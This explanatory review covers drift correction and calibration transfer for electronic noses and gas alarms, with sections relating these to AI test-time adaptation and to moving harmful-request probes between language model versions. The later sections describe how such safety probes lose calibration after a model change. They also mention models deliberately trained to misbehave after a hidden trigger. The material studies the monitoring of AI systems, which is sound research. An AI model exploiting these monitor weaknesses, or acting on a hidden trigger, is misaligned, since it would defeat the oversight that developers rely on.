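Padilla, Perera and colleagues (2010), in *Drift compensation of gas sensor array data by Orthogonal Signal Correction*, compared the method with component correction on ten months of data from 17 conducting-polymer sensors and three gases. They used the first 15 days to train the classifier and to decide how many components to remove, so they did not tune the settings on later data. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* gives these accuracies for the test data:

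| Method | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64–93% |
| Component correction | 78–97% |
| Orthogonal signal correction | 80–98% |

The two corrections differed by only a point or two at each end, so choosing between them mattered much less than applying either one.

Bax and colleagues tested orthogonal signal correction on odours sampled at a landfill in 2017, 2018 and 2019. They trained a nose with six metal-oxide sensors to recognise fresh waste, landfill gas, leachate (the liquid that drains from waste) and exhaust from the gas burner. A classifier trained on the 2017 samples was right for 86% of samples within that year and 55% of the 2019 samples. It labelled all the fresh waste from 2019 as leachate and all the leachate as fresh waste.

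The team then fitted the correction to the 2017 and 2018 data and used only those years to choose how many components to remove. Removing one component raised the cross-validated accuracy from 65.5% to 91.0%. Removing four gave an accuracy of only 76.7%, because fresh waste and leachate overlapped in the plots once three or four components were removed. On the 2019 samples, the one-component correction reached 75% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 65–84%.

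This is one of the better trials because no data from the test year were used for tuning. However, the 55% comes from a classifier trained only on 2017 data, while the correction also used data from 2018, so the extra year may account for some of the gain. The readings had already gone through the instrument's n-butanol correction. Bax and colleagues conclude that their method lengthens the time between recalibrations but does not remove the need for them.

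### Combining old and new classifiers

A classifier ensemble keeps the old classifiers and adds a new one whenever a new labelled batch arrives. Its answer is a weighted vote:

h(x) = β₁f₁(x) + β₂f₂(x) + … + β_T f_T(x)

where f₁ to f_T are classifiers trained on batches 1 to T. A common way to set the weights β is to test every classifier on the latest labelled batch and give more weight to those that do well. This assumes that the next batch will resemble the latest one.

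Vergara and colleagues, who made the 36-month recordings, tested such an ensemble on them. According to the scores reprinted by Zhang and Zhang, it averaged 80.0% over batches 2 to 10, compared with 68.0% for a single classifier trained on the previous batch. The largest gain was on batch 10, where the ensemble scored 65.0% and the single classifier 22.6%. On batch 7, however, the ensemble scored 69.5% and the single classifier 83.5%. Older classifiers can help, for instance by identifying a gas missing from recent batches, but they can also outvote a newer classifier that is correct.

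The ensemble used no labels from the batch under test, but it used all the labels from earlier batches, which came to 10,310 labelled recordings by batch 10. An ensemble therefore gets more out of regular recalibration, but it does not help an owner who cannot afford to recalibrate the nose.

Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, tried to lengthen the time between labelled batches by predicting how the classifiers' weights should change. They found the best weights for each training batch by exhaustive search, and noticed that a classifier's best weight was usually highest around the time of its own training data. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to each classifier's weight over time and extended the curves into the future. After training on batches 1 to 5, the method needed only the dates of later batches to set the weights.

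Liu and Tang's ensemble beat the others in their comparison, though they left out toluene because of the long gap in its recordings. All the methods lost accuracy over time, but theirs lost it more slowly. It needs at least four labelled batches before it can fit a curve.

### Adapting with a few new labels

Domain adaptation can work with few or no labels from the new conditions. A basic version that needs no labels shifts the new readings so that their average matches the old average. This corrects the drift exactly if the readings for every gas have drifted by the same amount and the mix of gases is unchanged.

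Matching the new average reading to the old one can introduce errors if the mix of gases has changed. Suppose the two-sensor nose was trained on equal amounts of ethanol and ammonia, so the average reading was (1.5, 1.5). The sensors have not drifted, but the nose then samples only ethanol for a week. The new average is (2, 1), and matching it to the old one moves every ethanol reading to (1.5, 1.5), on the boundary between the two categories.

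Zhang and Zhang's method avoids this problem by using some new labels. It is based on an extreme learning machine, a small neural network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, which a single matrix calculation can find. One variant chooses the output weights β to minimise

½‖β‖² + ½C_S(error on old samples)² + ½C_T(error on new labelled samples)²

Zhang and Zhang weight old samples by 0.01 (C_S) and new ones by 10 (C_T), so each new sample counts a thousand times as much as an old one. The other variant trains mainly on the new labelled samples and keeps its predictions on unlabelled new readings close to those of the old classifier.

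This table compares these variants with other methods on the 36-month recordings. Each method took its old data from the batch just before the one being tested, except the ensemble, which used all earlier batches.

| Method | Labels from the tested batch | Average accuracy, batches 2–10 | Accuracy, batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, no adaptation | 0 | 68.0% | 22.6% |
| Classifier ensemble | 0 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
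| Kernel alignment | 0 | 68.6% | 15.8% |
| Manifold regularisation | 0 | 48.2% | 12.4% |
| Alignment and regularisation together | 0 | 79.6% | 39.6% |
| Zhang and Zhang, first variant | 20 | 84.5% | 45.6% |
| Zhang and Zhang, first variant | 30 | 88.6% | 58.4% |
| Zhang and Zhang, second variant | 40 | 85.1% | 56.8% |
| Zhang and Zhang, second variant | 50 | 91.8% | 59.9% |

Kernel alignment compares readings in a way meant to reduce the difference between the old and new distributions, while manifold regularisation pushes the classifier to give similar readings the same label. Both use unlabelled readings from the new batch. Alignment helped far more when the training data were older. With training on batch 1, it raised average accuracy from 38.9% to 63.8%. Regularisation on its own did worse than no adaptation, and on batch 10 it scored below the 17% expected from guessing among six equally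 common gases.

New labels clearly helped, and so did giving them extra weight. An ordinary extreme learning machine that pooled the new labelled samples with the old averaged only 63.4%. But the 91.8% average overstates the overall accuracy of Zhang and Zhang's method, because it counts nine batches of very different sizes equally and the method did badly on batch 10, which is large. Weighting the batches by size lowers the average to about 83%. On batch 10, the ensemble did better without any labels from that batch than Zhang and Zhang's method did with 50.

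Fifty labels are also a lot for a small batch, almost a third of the 161 recordings in batch 4. The method selects the samples to label by finding those farthest apart in the whole batch, so the batch has to be complete first. That is easy with stored recordings that are already labeled. In the field, the air would be gone by the time the method selected a sample, so the operator would have to keep every air sample or present known gases instead.

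Zhang and Zhang describe their settings as "empirically set" and mention no validation data, so they may have tuned these on the test batches. The settings printed for the second variant give agreement with the old classifier 100,000 times the weight of the new labels, which would leave the labels almost no influence. The two values may be misprinted or in the wrong order.

Later methods needed fewer labels. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* describes a neural network by Yan and Zhang that used 10 known samples per batch and did slightly better than the first of Zhang and Zhang's variants. But small differences between methods on these recordings are not very reliable. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation*, studies divide the batches in different ways, many report only a single run, and the field may have fitted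 its algorithms to this one data set. Even a team that avoids tuning its settings on the test data may start from a design that became popular because it scored well on the same ten batches.

### Noses that learn from their own answers

Some methods use the classifier's own answers as labels. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* describes a 1997 trial by Holmberg and colleagues, who used three metal-oxide sensors and four alcohols. During the first ten days, they trained a separate model of the sensors' behaviour for each alcohol. Over the next 35 days, the system assigned each new sample to the alcohol whose model fitted best. To limit mistakes, it used the sample to update that model only when the model fitted clearly better than the others. Average accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for models that stayed fixed.

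The same review reports a larger gain for a classifier inspired by the immune system, which adds and removes stored examples as new samples arrive. In an 18-month trial with four sensors and five gases, it scored 95%, against 81% for a standard classifier. Neither method used reference samples after training.

In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) apply the idea to a pulse-based network. Its first part resembles Imam and Cleland's smell circuit and adjusts to new readings without labels, and a second part identifies the gas. The output neurons compete, and the network treats the winner as the correct answer and strengthens the connections that led to it. It processes one sample at a time and stores none, which suits a small, cheap device. In simulations on a real drift data set, it was clearly more accurate than the methods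 they chose for comparison. They also simulated random drift, sensor failures and abrupt changes.

This kind of learning is still unusual. Dong and colleagues list 22 earlier methods, and only five of them update from unlabelled readings while the nose is in use.

### Test-time adaptation

AI researchers call the same approach test-time adaptation. They update a model in use from unlabelled inputs, using its own predictions or input statistics as a guide. For example, a vision model might recompute the average and spread of its internal activity when images become foggy. This resembles matching the averages of old and new gas readings, and it has the same weakness when the mix of classes changes.

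Another common technique is entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how undecided a model is. With two classes and a probability p for one of them, it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when p is 0.5. After each group of inputs, the algorithm changes some of the model's weights slightly to reduce the average entropy. The hope is that the boundary between classes will move away from the places where new inputs cluster.

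The two-sensor nose shows both how this can work and how it can fail. Give its classifier an adjustable offset b, which starts at 0:

P(ethanol) = sigmoid(3(x₁ − x₂) + b)

Half the samples are ethanol and half ammonia, and the algorithm may change only the offset b. Suppose sensor 1 has lost 40% of its sensitivity. Ethanol now reads (1.2, 1), and the classifier labels it correctly with a confidence of 0.65. Its confidence for ammonia is already close to 1, so the easiest way to reduce entropy is to raise its confidence for ethanol. The algorithm corrects for the drift without any labels by raising b until it settles at 1.8, where the confidence is 0.92 for both gases.

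Now suppose adaptation begins only after sensor 1 has lost 60%, perhaps because the nose was in storage. Ethanol reads (0.8, 1), and the classifier labels it ammonia, again with a confidence of 0.65. The algorithm again raises the classifier's confidence in its answer, this time by lowering b. Each update makes ethanol look more like ammonia to the classifier, so the next update lowers b further. Eventually the classifier labels everything ammonia with near certainty, which researchers call collapse. Average entropy, which the algorithm minimizes, is then close to zero even though the classifier can no longer tell ethanol from ammonia.

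The outcome depends on which samples the algorithm has already adapted to. If it had been running since the sensor was new, b would have risen gradually to 2.7 by the time of the 60% loss, and the classifier would label both gases correctly with a confidence of 0.89. But if the nose is exposed only to ammonia for a long time, each update lowers b slightly, and the next ethanol sample may fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

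Short tests can miss failures in methods that adapt a model to drift. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested test-time adaptation methods on very long streams of images whose distortions, such as blur and noise, kept changing. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually became less accurate than a model that never adapted. Resetting an adapting model to its original weights at regular intervals matched or beat the more elaborate methods on every benchmark in the study.

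Resetting worked because fog and blur are temporary, so the original model was still a reasonable starting point. An ageing sensor does not recover. If the nose with the 60% loss resets b to 0, it starts from the same wrong label for ethanol and collapses again. A drifting nose would need to reset to a more recent version of its classifier, and someone would have to confirm with known samples that this version still worked.

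### Can unlabelled readings be enough?

Dong and colleagues argue that an electronic nose should be able to adapt during use without any true labels, because collecting them severely constrains real applications. De Vito and colleagues made a related argument in 2012. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation*, they saw drift as a gradual change that a model should follow using unlabelled samples, rather than a disturbance to remove. They thought the nose already collects most of the data needed for this.

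In *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*, Alisa Rudnitskaya takes the opposite position, finding it "difficult to envisage" that adaptive correction could work without any standard samples after the first calibration. She points out that nobody had proposed what to do once drift makes the system start assigning new samples to the wrong classes. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* is more favourable to the newer methods but also warns that wrong self-assigned labels can build up over repeated updates.

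The disagreement is partly about how sensors behave. Learning from self-assigned labels depends on smooth drift, as described earlier, and on every gas turning up regularly. Trials on stored recordings often come close to meeting these requirements, but conditions in the field may not. Holmberg's rule of updating only on clear cases helps with samples near the boundary, but not with drifted samples that the classifier mislabels confidently.

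Unlabelled adaptation has produced gains, so there is a good case for using it between reference samples, but the evidence does not support using it to replace them. In 2018, Rudnitskaya found no correction method that anyone had tested in real use over a long period. The landfill trial has since partly filled that gap, but its team still expected to recalibrate. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often calibrate with labelled data because it reliably restores performance.

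Rudnitskaya suggests a compromise that uses adaptation to reduce how many standard samples a nose needs, or how often it needs them. Active learning can also reduce the work by having the system choose which new samples a person should label. People sometimes label samples wrongly, and *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* describes a method that estimates how likely each new label is to be wrong.

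A reference sample is useful even if the algorithm never learns from it. In the collapsed two-sensor nose, confidence is high and entropy is low, but the nose would label a single known sample of ethanol "ammonia", which would expose the failure. Some known samples have to stay out of the adaptation to serve as an independent check, because a classifier will usually label a sample correctly if it has just trained on it.

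## Moving a calibration to another instrument or model

Training an electronic nose can take hundreds of samples, so a manufacturer would like to train one unit and copy its classifier to all the others. This usually fails because two units of the same design give different readings for the same gas. Calibration transfer makes a calibration built on one instrument work on another, or on the same instrument later, with few new measurements. It relies on transfer samples, which both instruments measure.

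In 1991, chemists at the University of Washington published two of the most widely used methods. They worked with spectrometers, which identify a substance by how much light it absorbs at many wavelengths. Kowalski, Veltkamp and Wang's patent on these methods, *Calibration transfer for analytical instruments*, treats using a calibration on a second instrument and using it on an aged one as nearly the same problem with different causes.

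### Why identical instruments disagree

Even among metal-oxide sensors of the same model, the sites where gas reacts are distributed differently on each film. Laref, Losson and colleagues (2018), in *Support Vector Machine Regression for Calibration Transfer between Electronic Noses*, measured the effects with two identical units for monitoring nitrogen dioxide near roads. Each unit had one electrochemical sensor and two metal-oxide sensors, and both had the same history of use.

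The baselines of the two electrochemical sensors differed by about 12 millivolts, equivalent to 75 parts per billion (ppb) of nitrogen dioxide. The target concentrations ran from 25 to 250 ppb. Sensitivity differed too. At 25 ppb, one type of metal-oxide sensor gave 33 millivolts in one unit and 51 in the other. The maker of the other metal-oxide sensor specified a resistance of 50 kilohms, plus or minus 35, so one sensor could have almost six times the resistance of another and both would meet the specification.

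### Slope and offset

The simplest correction treats each reading separately. Suppose the first device reads 2 for a weak sample and 10 for a strong one, while the second device reads 3 and 7. Between the two samples, the first device's reading rises by 8 and the second's by 4, so the slope is 2. Doubling the second device's 3 gives 6, which is 4 too high, so

corrected = 2 × reading − 4

A reading of 5 on the second device then becomes 6.

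Two transfer samples always fit a straight line perfectly, so they can't show whether the true relationship is straight. Suppose that, according to the line, a third sample that reads 5 on the second device should read 6 on the first. If it reads 7 instead, the relationship is curved or one of the measurements is wrong.

Engineers can correct either the sensors' readings or the concentration that the calibration model predicts. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* describes two studies of liquid sensors in which correcting the predicted concentration was the least effective method. The model has already combined all the sensors' readings into one number, so a single slope and offset can't undo errors that differ from sensor to sensor.

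### Direct standardisation

Correcting each sensor separately also fails when a sensor's relative sensitivity to different gases varies between units. The two-sensor nose from earlier reads (2, 1) for ethanol and (1, 2) for ammonia. If sensor 1 in a second unit has half the normal sensitivity to ethanol but normal sensitivity to ammonia, that unit reads (1, 1) for ethanol and (1, 2) for ammonia. No single slope can correct sensor 1, because its ethanol reading needs doubling and its ammonia reading is already right.

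Direct standardisation solves this by predicting each reading of the first instrument from all the readings of the second:

X₁ = X₂F + offset

Each row of X₁ and X₂ holds the readings for one transfer sample on the first and second instruments. The matrix F holds the weights, which come from a least-squares fit. If clean air reads zero on both noses, the offset is zero, and one sample of each gas gives

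corrected sensor 1 = 3 × sensor 1 − sensor 2

corrected sensor 2 = sensor 2

This turns (1, 1) into (2, 1) and leaves (1, 2) as it is, so the original classifier works on the second nose. The fit requires only that both instruments measured the same samples, so it doesn't need the names of the gases.

For an instrument with p readings, each column of F has p weights, and the offset adds one more unknown. A unique fit therefore needs at least p + 1 sufficiently different samples, or nine for an array with eight readings, and noise raises that number. Spectrometers measure hundreds of wavelengths, and Laref and colleagues kept 900 numbers from each measurement, so F has 810,000 entries. With too few samples, infinitely many versions of F fit the samples perfectly. The usual calculation gives the one with the smallest weights, which may not be the right one.

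Piecewise direct standardisation reduces the number of unknowns by predicting each channel of the first instrument from a small window of neighbouring channels on the second. With a window of three, each channel has three weights and an offset, so four samples can determine them however many channels there are. In matrix form, F is zero except in a band around its diagonal.

Kowalski and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with two invented substances and a second spectrometer whose response was curved. For one substance, the piecewise method reached a very small error with three transfer samples. For the other, direct standardisation needed seven transfer samples to beat a new model built from those samples alone.

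A window suits a spectrum because neighbouring wavelengths carry similar information, and a slight misalignment moves a peak from one channel to the next. The sensors in an array have no such order. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* gives this as the reason most work on sensor arrays uses the direct method. It also describes an exception. When Fernandez and colleagues transferred calibrations across temperature differences of up to 50 °C, the piecewise method needed five transfer samples and the direct method needed 11. Windows may have worked because the sensors used temperature cycling, so their readings formed a curve much like a spectrum.

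### Choosing the transfer samples

Transfer samples should cover the range of readings the instrument will produce in use. The Kennard–Stone algorithm, which many studies use, starts with the two samples whose readings are farthest apart. It then repeatedly adds the sample whose nearest chosen sample is farthest away. From readings of 1, 2, 5 and 10, it would take 1 and 10 first, then 5, then 2. A variant called SPXY also takes into account differences in the known concentrations.

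Kowalski and colleagues instead pick the sample with the highest leverage, or greatest potential influence on the fit. They then remove from each remaining sample whatever it shares with the chosen one, and repeat. Both approaches favour extreme samples, and faulty measurements are often extreme, so someone has to remove the faulty ones first.

Samples from only one category can make a transfer worse than useless. Suppose the engineer fits F to the second nose using ethanol alone. The version of F with the smallest weights gives

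corrected sensor 1 = sensor 1 + sensor 2

corrected sensor 2 = (sensor 1 + sensor 2) / 2

The correction changes ethanol's reading from (1, 1) to (2, 1), as it should. But it also changes ammonia's from (1, 2) to (3, 1.5), which the original classifier labels as ethanol with a confidence of 0.99. The classifier would have labelled the uncorrected ammonia reading correctly, with a confidence of 0.95. Testing the corrected nose on more ethanol would not reveal the mistake.

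### Trials with laboratory gases

Fonollosa Magrinyà, Fernández Romero and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration transfer and drift counteraction in chemical sensor arrays using Direct Standardization*, exposed five twin units with eight sensors each to ethanol, ethylene, carbon monoxide and methane. They calibrated one unit and mapped the other units' signals onto that unit's signals. According to *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*, they used ten concentrations of each gas and took two per gas as transfer samples, eight in all. Direct standardisation and piecewise direct standardisation gave lower errors than the two other methods they tried. Direct standardisation also worked within a single unit across several days.

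Laref and colleagues tested how much work a transfer saves. They made 508 measurements with both units exposed to the same nitrogen dioxide in pure air. They mapped the second unit's readings onto the first's using support vector regression, which can fit curved relationships, instead of the matrix F. Their method needed 10 transfer samples to bring the typical error down to 8.7 ppb. Classical direct standardisation needed at least 30 to reach a stable, acceptable error, and a new calibration of the second unit needed at least 60.

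The saving is large, but the task was easy. It involved one pollutant and no interfering gases. The 508 measurements covered only ten concentrations, so every test measurement had many near-copies in the training data. As a next step, the researchers proposed putting the units in official monitoring stations.

Transfer samples of a single gas are sometimes enough. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* describes a transfer from one nose to five others, each with three metal-oxide sensors, using only five samples of formaldehyde. Predicted concentrations of formaldehyde, benzene and toluene all improved, though by different amounts on different units. This would be expected if the units differed mostly by a gain that was the same for every gas, unlike the gain in the two-sensor example, which depended on the gas.

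### Trials with breath, urine and waste

Human breath is harder, because nobody can prepare a standard sample of it. Jaeschke, Padilla and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Breath Analyzer (MBA)*, had 15 healthy teenagers breathe into three identical devices, one after the other. They did this after a 12-hour fast and again four hours after eating a hamburger, on three days, each a week apart. The classifier had to tell fasting breath from breath after the meal.

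A classifier trained on device 1 reached an AUC of 0.89 on that device, but only 0.73 on device 2 and 0.76 on device 3. Classifiers trained separately on devices 2 and 3 scored 0.93 and 0.91, so the sensors were adequate for the task, and the loss came from differences between devices.

Transfer recovered some of this loss, but only with many samples. Direct and piecewise standardisation generally did best with 40, the most that Jaeschke and colleagues tried and nearly as many as the 48 used to train the original classifier. On device 3, adding the labelled transfer samples to the training data without any correction worked better than standardising. Direct standardisation on device 2 did worse than no correction when they paired each device 1 breath with a similar device 2 breath instead of the same person's next breath.

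They also tried transfer samples of fasting breath alone, because healthy volunteers are easier to find than patients with a given disease. Direct standardisation failed, much as in the ethanol example. The piecewise method gave a slight gain only with a window of one, which corrects each sensor separately. Two other methods worked better with a single category. One maps a few combinations of readings that are important for classification. The other matches how the readings vary together and needs no labels, but its best setting was different on each device, and finding it required labelled samples.

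*Development of a Calibration Transfer Methodology and Experimental Setup* (2025), from the Politecnico di Milano and two hospitals, addresses the shortage of stable samples by using synthetic urine as the transfer sample. The classifier had to distinguish between plain human urine, urine with added acetone, and urine with added 4-heptanone, a compound linked to prostate cancer. The team chose three synthetic recipes whose sensor readings overlapped with those of real urine. They regrouped the sensors from three chambers into four arrays of six, and also tested arrays combined in pairs. The classifier scored 79% on the array it was trained on, compared with about 33% for guessing.

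| Transfer | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with direct standardisation | Transfer samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array 1 to array 2 | 37% | 80% | 15 |
| Array 1 to array 3 | 41% | 78% | 19 |
| Array 1 to array 4 | 55% | 75% | 12 |
| Arrays 1 and 2 to arrays 3 and 4 | 55% | 77% | 8 |

Choosing transfer samples at random gave more than 70% accuracy in only one of 16 cases. The corrected figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tried many combinations of recipe, selection method and sample number and reported the ones that scored best on the urine recordings. The confidence intervals are also wide (61% to 93% for the first row). Still, the gains are too large to come entirely from picking the best results, and they suggest that a transfer sample needn't belong to one of the classifier's categories if its readings fall in the same region.

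Each sample takes more work outdoors. In *Realization of a network of electronic noses*, Lotesoriere, Bax and colleagues installed two noses at the fence of a waste treatment plant and trained each on more than 100 samples from five campaigns over a year. A panel of people had to measure the odour concentration of the samples. From fifty samples measured on both units, the team looked for the smallest number that would transfer the calibration with its target accuracy. The team concluded that networks of several noses are feasible.

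Another option is to train on several units from the start, so that the model learns to ignore differences between them. Solórzano, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-unit calibration rejects inherent device variability of chemical sensor arrays*, report that such a model worked on new units with no significant loss of accuracy and no transfer samples. This suits a manufacturer with many units better than a hospital that owns one.

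### Why spectrometers have an easier time

Calibration transfer has a longer record in near-infrared spectrometers than in electronic noses because factories use the spectrometers to monitor production. *Calibration Transfer and Measurement Stability of Near-Infrared Spectrometers* applied the piecewise method to gasoline measured on two spectrometers. A user would typically build the calibration in a central laboratory and move it to an instrument on the production line.

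A sealed bottle of gasoline can be carried from one spectrometer to another, but a breath is gone once an electronic nose has sampled it. How strongly a substance absorbs each wavelength is a property of the substance, so readings from two spectrometers differ mostly in brightness and alignment. Metal-oxide sensors can also differ in how strongly they react to each gas. Methods that worked with a handful of samples on spectrometers may therefore need many more on electronic noses.

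### Keeping a concept detector when the model changes

In AI, the new instrument may be a camera or an upgraded mammography machine, but it can also be a new version of the model. This second case matters for concept detectors, which read a model's internal activity to tell, for instance, whether a request is harmful. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The simplest concept detector, a linear probe, computes

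score = w · x + b

where x is the activation at one layer, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. If developers replace the model, x changes and the probe may no longer fit.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained on one model still works on another without correction. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, using 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds contain alarming words, as in the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?". He then applied each probe to two models developed from the same base. One was a distilled model, which had learned from text written by a stronger reasoning model, and the other was the developer's chat model.

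He also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated between the base model and its successor:

| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC on the distilled model (rotation) | AUC on the chat model (rotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (34.9°) | 0.872 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35.1°) | 0.925 (24.2°) |
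| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31.2°) | 0.926 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (30.5°) | 0.938 (17.1°) |

The AUC hardly changed despite the rotation, so the size of the rotation was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked. A 30° rotation alone would leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. On the distilled models, it kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. A probe responds only to changes along w, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect its output.

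AUC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, so an engineer who checked only the AUC would miss a shift in the scores. A working filter also needs a threshold, and its results were less stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. The ranking survived, but the scores seem to have shifted, much as a sensor's readings do when its baseline moves.

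The threshold also failed to carry over to new prompts on the same model. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the original unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the separate set. The probes had partly learned how harmful requests are typically phrased, and a probe moved to a new model keeps that flaw.

Other tools have had mixed results after fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Tsatsos summarises work by Kissane and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into a dictionary of features. On Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that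 features from base models stayed relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns.

### Fitting a map between two models

Two models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so a probe trained on one can't be applied unchanged to the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped activations between such models with a matrix and an offset, as in direct standardisation. They ran the same text through both models and fitted one map in each direction, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. To reuse a small model's probe, they mapped the larger model's activations into the small model's space and applied the probe there.

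Fitting the maps took 180,000 samples of web text, most of them capped at 512 tokens, which gives up to about 92 million pairs of activations. The scale is partly due to the length of the activations, which have 4,096 numbers each in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the probe study. By the p + 1 rule, a unique map from such a model requires at least 4,097 sufficiently different activations, compared with nine samples for an array with eight readings.

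Chen and colleagues moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million and tested them on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. On average, probes that used the full activation were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few features did better than chance on most tasks. They recognised programming languages and human languages poorly until the team retrained them on the larger model.

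The team also transferred steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change its output, in this case to make it answer in another language. The next table gives the share of answers in the target language when the smaller of two Gemma-2 models used its own vector and when it used the larger model's. None of the 163 prompts asked for that language.

| Language | Model's own vector | Transferred vector |
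|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Languages that were more common in web text tended to transfer better. The map was trained on plenty of German but little Latvian, so it had few examples of the activity that Latvian produces. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly between chat models. Chen and colleagues suspect this was because chat models use special tokens to mark turns, and these don't occur in ordinary web text. In both cases, the transfer samples probably didn't cover what the map later had to transfer, as with the nose whose engineer used only ethanol.

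Another method takes less compute and needs no text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between two models' token vectors. It used the map to move steering vectors between models in the Llama 3 family and between models in the GPT-2 family, provided that the two models' token vectors had a similar geometry. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) fitted such a map by least squares on 100,000 shared tokens and used it to transfer a probe from a reasoning model trained for one task to a general one.

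### How similar the two problems are

Pairing samples is much easier with language models than with electronic noses. An engineer can give exactly the same text to two models as often as necessary, whereas Jaeschke and colleagues had to use two consecutive breaths from the same person. Collecting the many samples needed to map between models is therefore less of a burden than it seems.

The harder problem is that two models may not represent the same features. Twin noses have the same kinds of sensor, so each reading on one has a counterpart on the other. Transfer between noses that use different technologies is a closer comparison. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* describes an attempt by Shaham and colleagues to map between an array of vibrating quartz crystals and an array of conducting polymers, using the vapours of 23 compounds. They needed the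 entire calibration set as transfer samples, which removed much of the benefit of a transfer. Mapping from the quartz array to the polymer array also produced more errors than the reverse.

No map can restore a distinction that the second instrument or model doesn't make. If a new model has the same activation for two requests, for example, a transferred probe must give them the same score. The size of the first model also limits what a map can transfer. When Chen and colleagues mapped features from a small model into a larger one, the features could occupy no more dimensions than the small model had, so they couldn't capture anything the larger model represented in its other dimensions.

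Probes seem to transfer better between models with a shared origin. Tsatsos cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models they had trained to misbehave after a trigger. A direction that detected the trigger in one model also worked in models with other hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but it did not work across different base models. The successes with unchanged probes also come from models with a common base, so they are weak evidence that a probe would work on a replacement trained from scratch.

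A map that fits well on average may still fail for a particular detector. Harmful requests probably make up a small share of web text, so errors on them would barely affect the average fit, just as errors on Latvian barely did. An engineer has to test the transferred detector by running labelled examples of the concept through the new model, and set the threshold again.

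## Surveys and field trials of detectors in use

American homes had more than 38 million carbon monoxide detectors by 2007, and several teams have tested how well such alarms work after years of use. A household alarm usually has one sensor and sounds when the gas stays above a threshold for long enough. It can lose its response to the gas without any visible sign, but it has no learned categories, so evidence about confusion between categories has to come from trials of electronic noses, which are fewer and smaller.

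### Household carbon monoxide alarms

Ryan and Arnold (2011) tested 30 detectors in use and found that more than half sounded too early or too late. Twelve of the 30 (40 per cent) failed to sound at hazardous concentrations, although they appeared to be working. Because the sample was small, the true share of detectors that fail this way could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths, even if the homes were typical.

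McElwain's *Interesting article* reposts a March 2010 *Columbus Dispatch* report with interim results for 28 detectors from homes in Athens, Ohio. Of the 15 faulty detectors, six didn't work at all, four stayed silent at the lowest concentration, and five sounded too early. The final 40% therefore probably includes both dead alarms and weakened ones, some of which might still sound in a severe leak.

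Pressing the test button would not have revealed most of these faults. Heather Caldwell, a spokeswoman for the alarm maker Kidde, told the newspaper that the button checks only whether the alarm has power and works mechanically. Testing the sensor requires exposing it to carbon monoxide, which the button does not do, so an alarm with a dead sensor can still beep.

An earlier study by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies alarms in the United States, was much more reassuring. In *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Field Study*, Moloney (2004) concluded that the alarms were "providing the necessary signaling protection". UL had collected alarms from manufacturers and shops in 1999 and given 70 of them to its own staff, who returned them for testing every few months until March 2004. Each time, UL exposed the alarms to three concentrations of carbon monoxide and timed how long they took to sound.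 At 400 ppm, for example, an alarm has to sound after 4 to 15 minutes.

Of the first 15 alarms in the study's tables that lasted until the final test, seven missed the time limits for at least one concentration in March 1999, mostly by sounding too early. Eight did so in March 2004: five sounded too early, two sounded too late, and one, which had been in a house fire, was silent at the two lower concentrations. About half of these alarms therefore missed the limits, much as in Ryan and Arnold's sample, but far fewer were silent. Moloney judged the alarms favourably by a looser criterion, that an alarm should sound while people can still react.

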